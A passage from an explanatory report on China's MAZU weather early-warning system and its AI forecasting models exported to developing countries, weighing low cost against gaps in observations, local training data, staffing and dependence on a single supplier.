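An international version of Fenghe answers questions in Chinese and English as part of MAZU, the early-warning system that CMA offers to other countries. CMA launched MAZU in Shanghai in July 2025 to warn of disasters including storms, floods and heatwaves (Bland, *China’s extreme weather AI tools can help countries adapt*). Pakistan and Ethiopia were among the countries using it by April 2026.

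Djibouti, in East Africa, has its own version of MAZU. China Daily's *Initiatives boost early weather warnings* (2026) reported that CMA formally delivered an upgrade, MAZU Djibouti 2.0, on 17 July 2026 and expected to finish installing it by the end of the year. The system makes three-day forecasts every six hours and lets staff send an alert with one click. The upgrade reduces the grid spacing from 9 km to 3 km, which raises the number of grid points across the country's roughly 23,000 square kilometres from about 290 to 2,600.

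On the same day, CMA presented the MAZU-FengYun Satellite AI Box, which combines equipment for receiving data from China's Fengyun satellites with AI software that analyses the data and makes forecasts on the spot. Earlier MAZU services mainly supplied finished products, so the box gives a weather service more control over its forecasts. The satellites' data are open to 141 countries and regions, according to Xinhua's *China unveils first Fengyun satellite AI models for extreme weather* (2026).

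The main argument for such exports is their low cost. Qi Yuan, head of the Shanghai institute that helped develop FuXi, told Xinmin Weekly in 2024 that very few countries can build their own forecasting systems, but that developing countries could afford AI that runs on a single computing card. The public version of Fengqing already runs on one, so a small weather service could use it to forecast for its own region whenever it wanted.

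The argument doesn't apply to every AI model. At two bytes per parameter, Fenghe needs about 212 GB of memory, eight times as much as the public Fengqing. A country may therefore be able to compute a forecast on its own machine but need a foreign cloud service to put it into words.

Many of the countries in China's Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of investment and cooperation abroad, lack observations as well as computers, according to China Daily's *AI weather model to aid BRI nations* (2026). Cheap models don't solve that problem. In the earlier example, a thermometer reading corrected a forecast of 28 °C that had a typical error of 1 °C. The combined estimate has a typical error of only

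1 / √(1 + 4) = 0.45 °C

Without the thermometer, the error stays at 1 °C even with a finer grid. Satellites supply some of the missing data, but forecasters also need rain gauges to check forecasts and correct regular errors.

Local training data are scarce too. CMA and Thailand are setting up a joint laboratory for forecasts weeks to months ahead, with a director from each country. People's Daily's *人工智能气象服务系统“风和”大语言模型发布* (2026) lists adapting models with few examples of past disasters as one of the laboratory's two main technical problems. A few local floods are also not enough to show whether a model works in a particular valley.

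Staffing is another limit. Leta Bekele Gudina of the Ethiopian Meteorological Institute told China Daily that Ethiopia hoped to train local professionals and fill its gap in nowcasting. Mongolia also wants AI nowcasting, which depends on satellite and radar data and on people who can act within minutes. A one-click alert saves little time if nobody is on duty at night or villages have no plan for responding.

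A demonstration project that began in March 2026 may show how well the systems work under these conditions. China's science ministry initiated it and CMA leads it, according to *AI Weather Alert System for BRI Countries* (Wang, 2026). It will combine AI and physics models and run for at least six months in more than six countries. Its leader, Han Wei, expects the warnings to reach about 10 million people, a small number given that Ethiopia alone has more than 120 million. Six months may be too short to include a rare flood, so the project will be a better test of whether the equipment and staff can keep a service running than of warnings for extreme weather.

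The number of countries using MAZU is weak evidence of how well it works. *WAIC 2026 brings AI-powered weather intelligence to global agriculture* (2026) reports a plan to take MAZU to 30 countries within five years, but also reports that it has already supported uses in more than 40. The larger number probably includes much lighter uses, such as advice for farmers. The same article credits MAZU with more than 94% accuracy in forecasting crop yields, but if a country's yields usually change by 5% from one year to the next, repeating last year's figure would be about 95% accurate.

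Countries that adopt MAZU may also come to depend on China for data, repairs and updates. Open weights reduce this risk because a weather service can keep running a model it has downloaded, but every new forecast still needs an initial state. Korea's weather service gets initial states from three sources, so it could lose one and still make AI forecasts. In Djibouti's new system, the monitoring chips, forecasting models and warning terminals come from the same supplier, so a dispute or a lapse in support could affect all of them at once.
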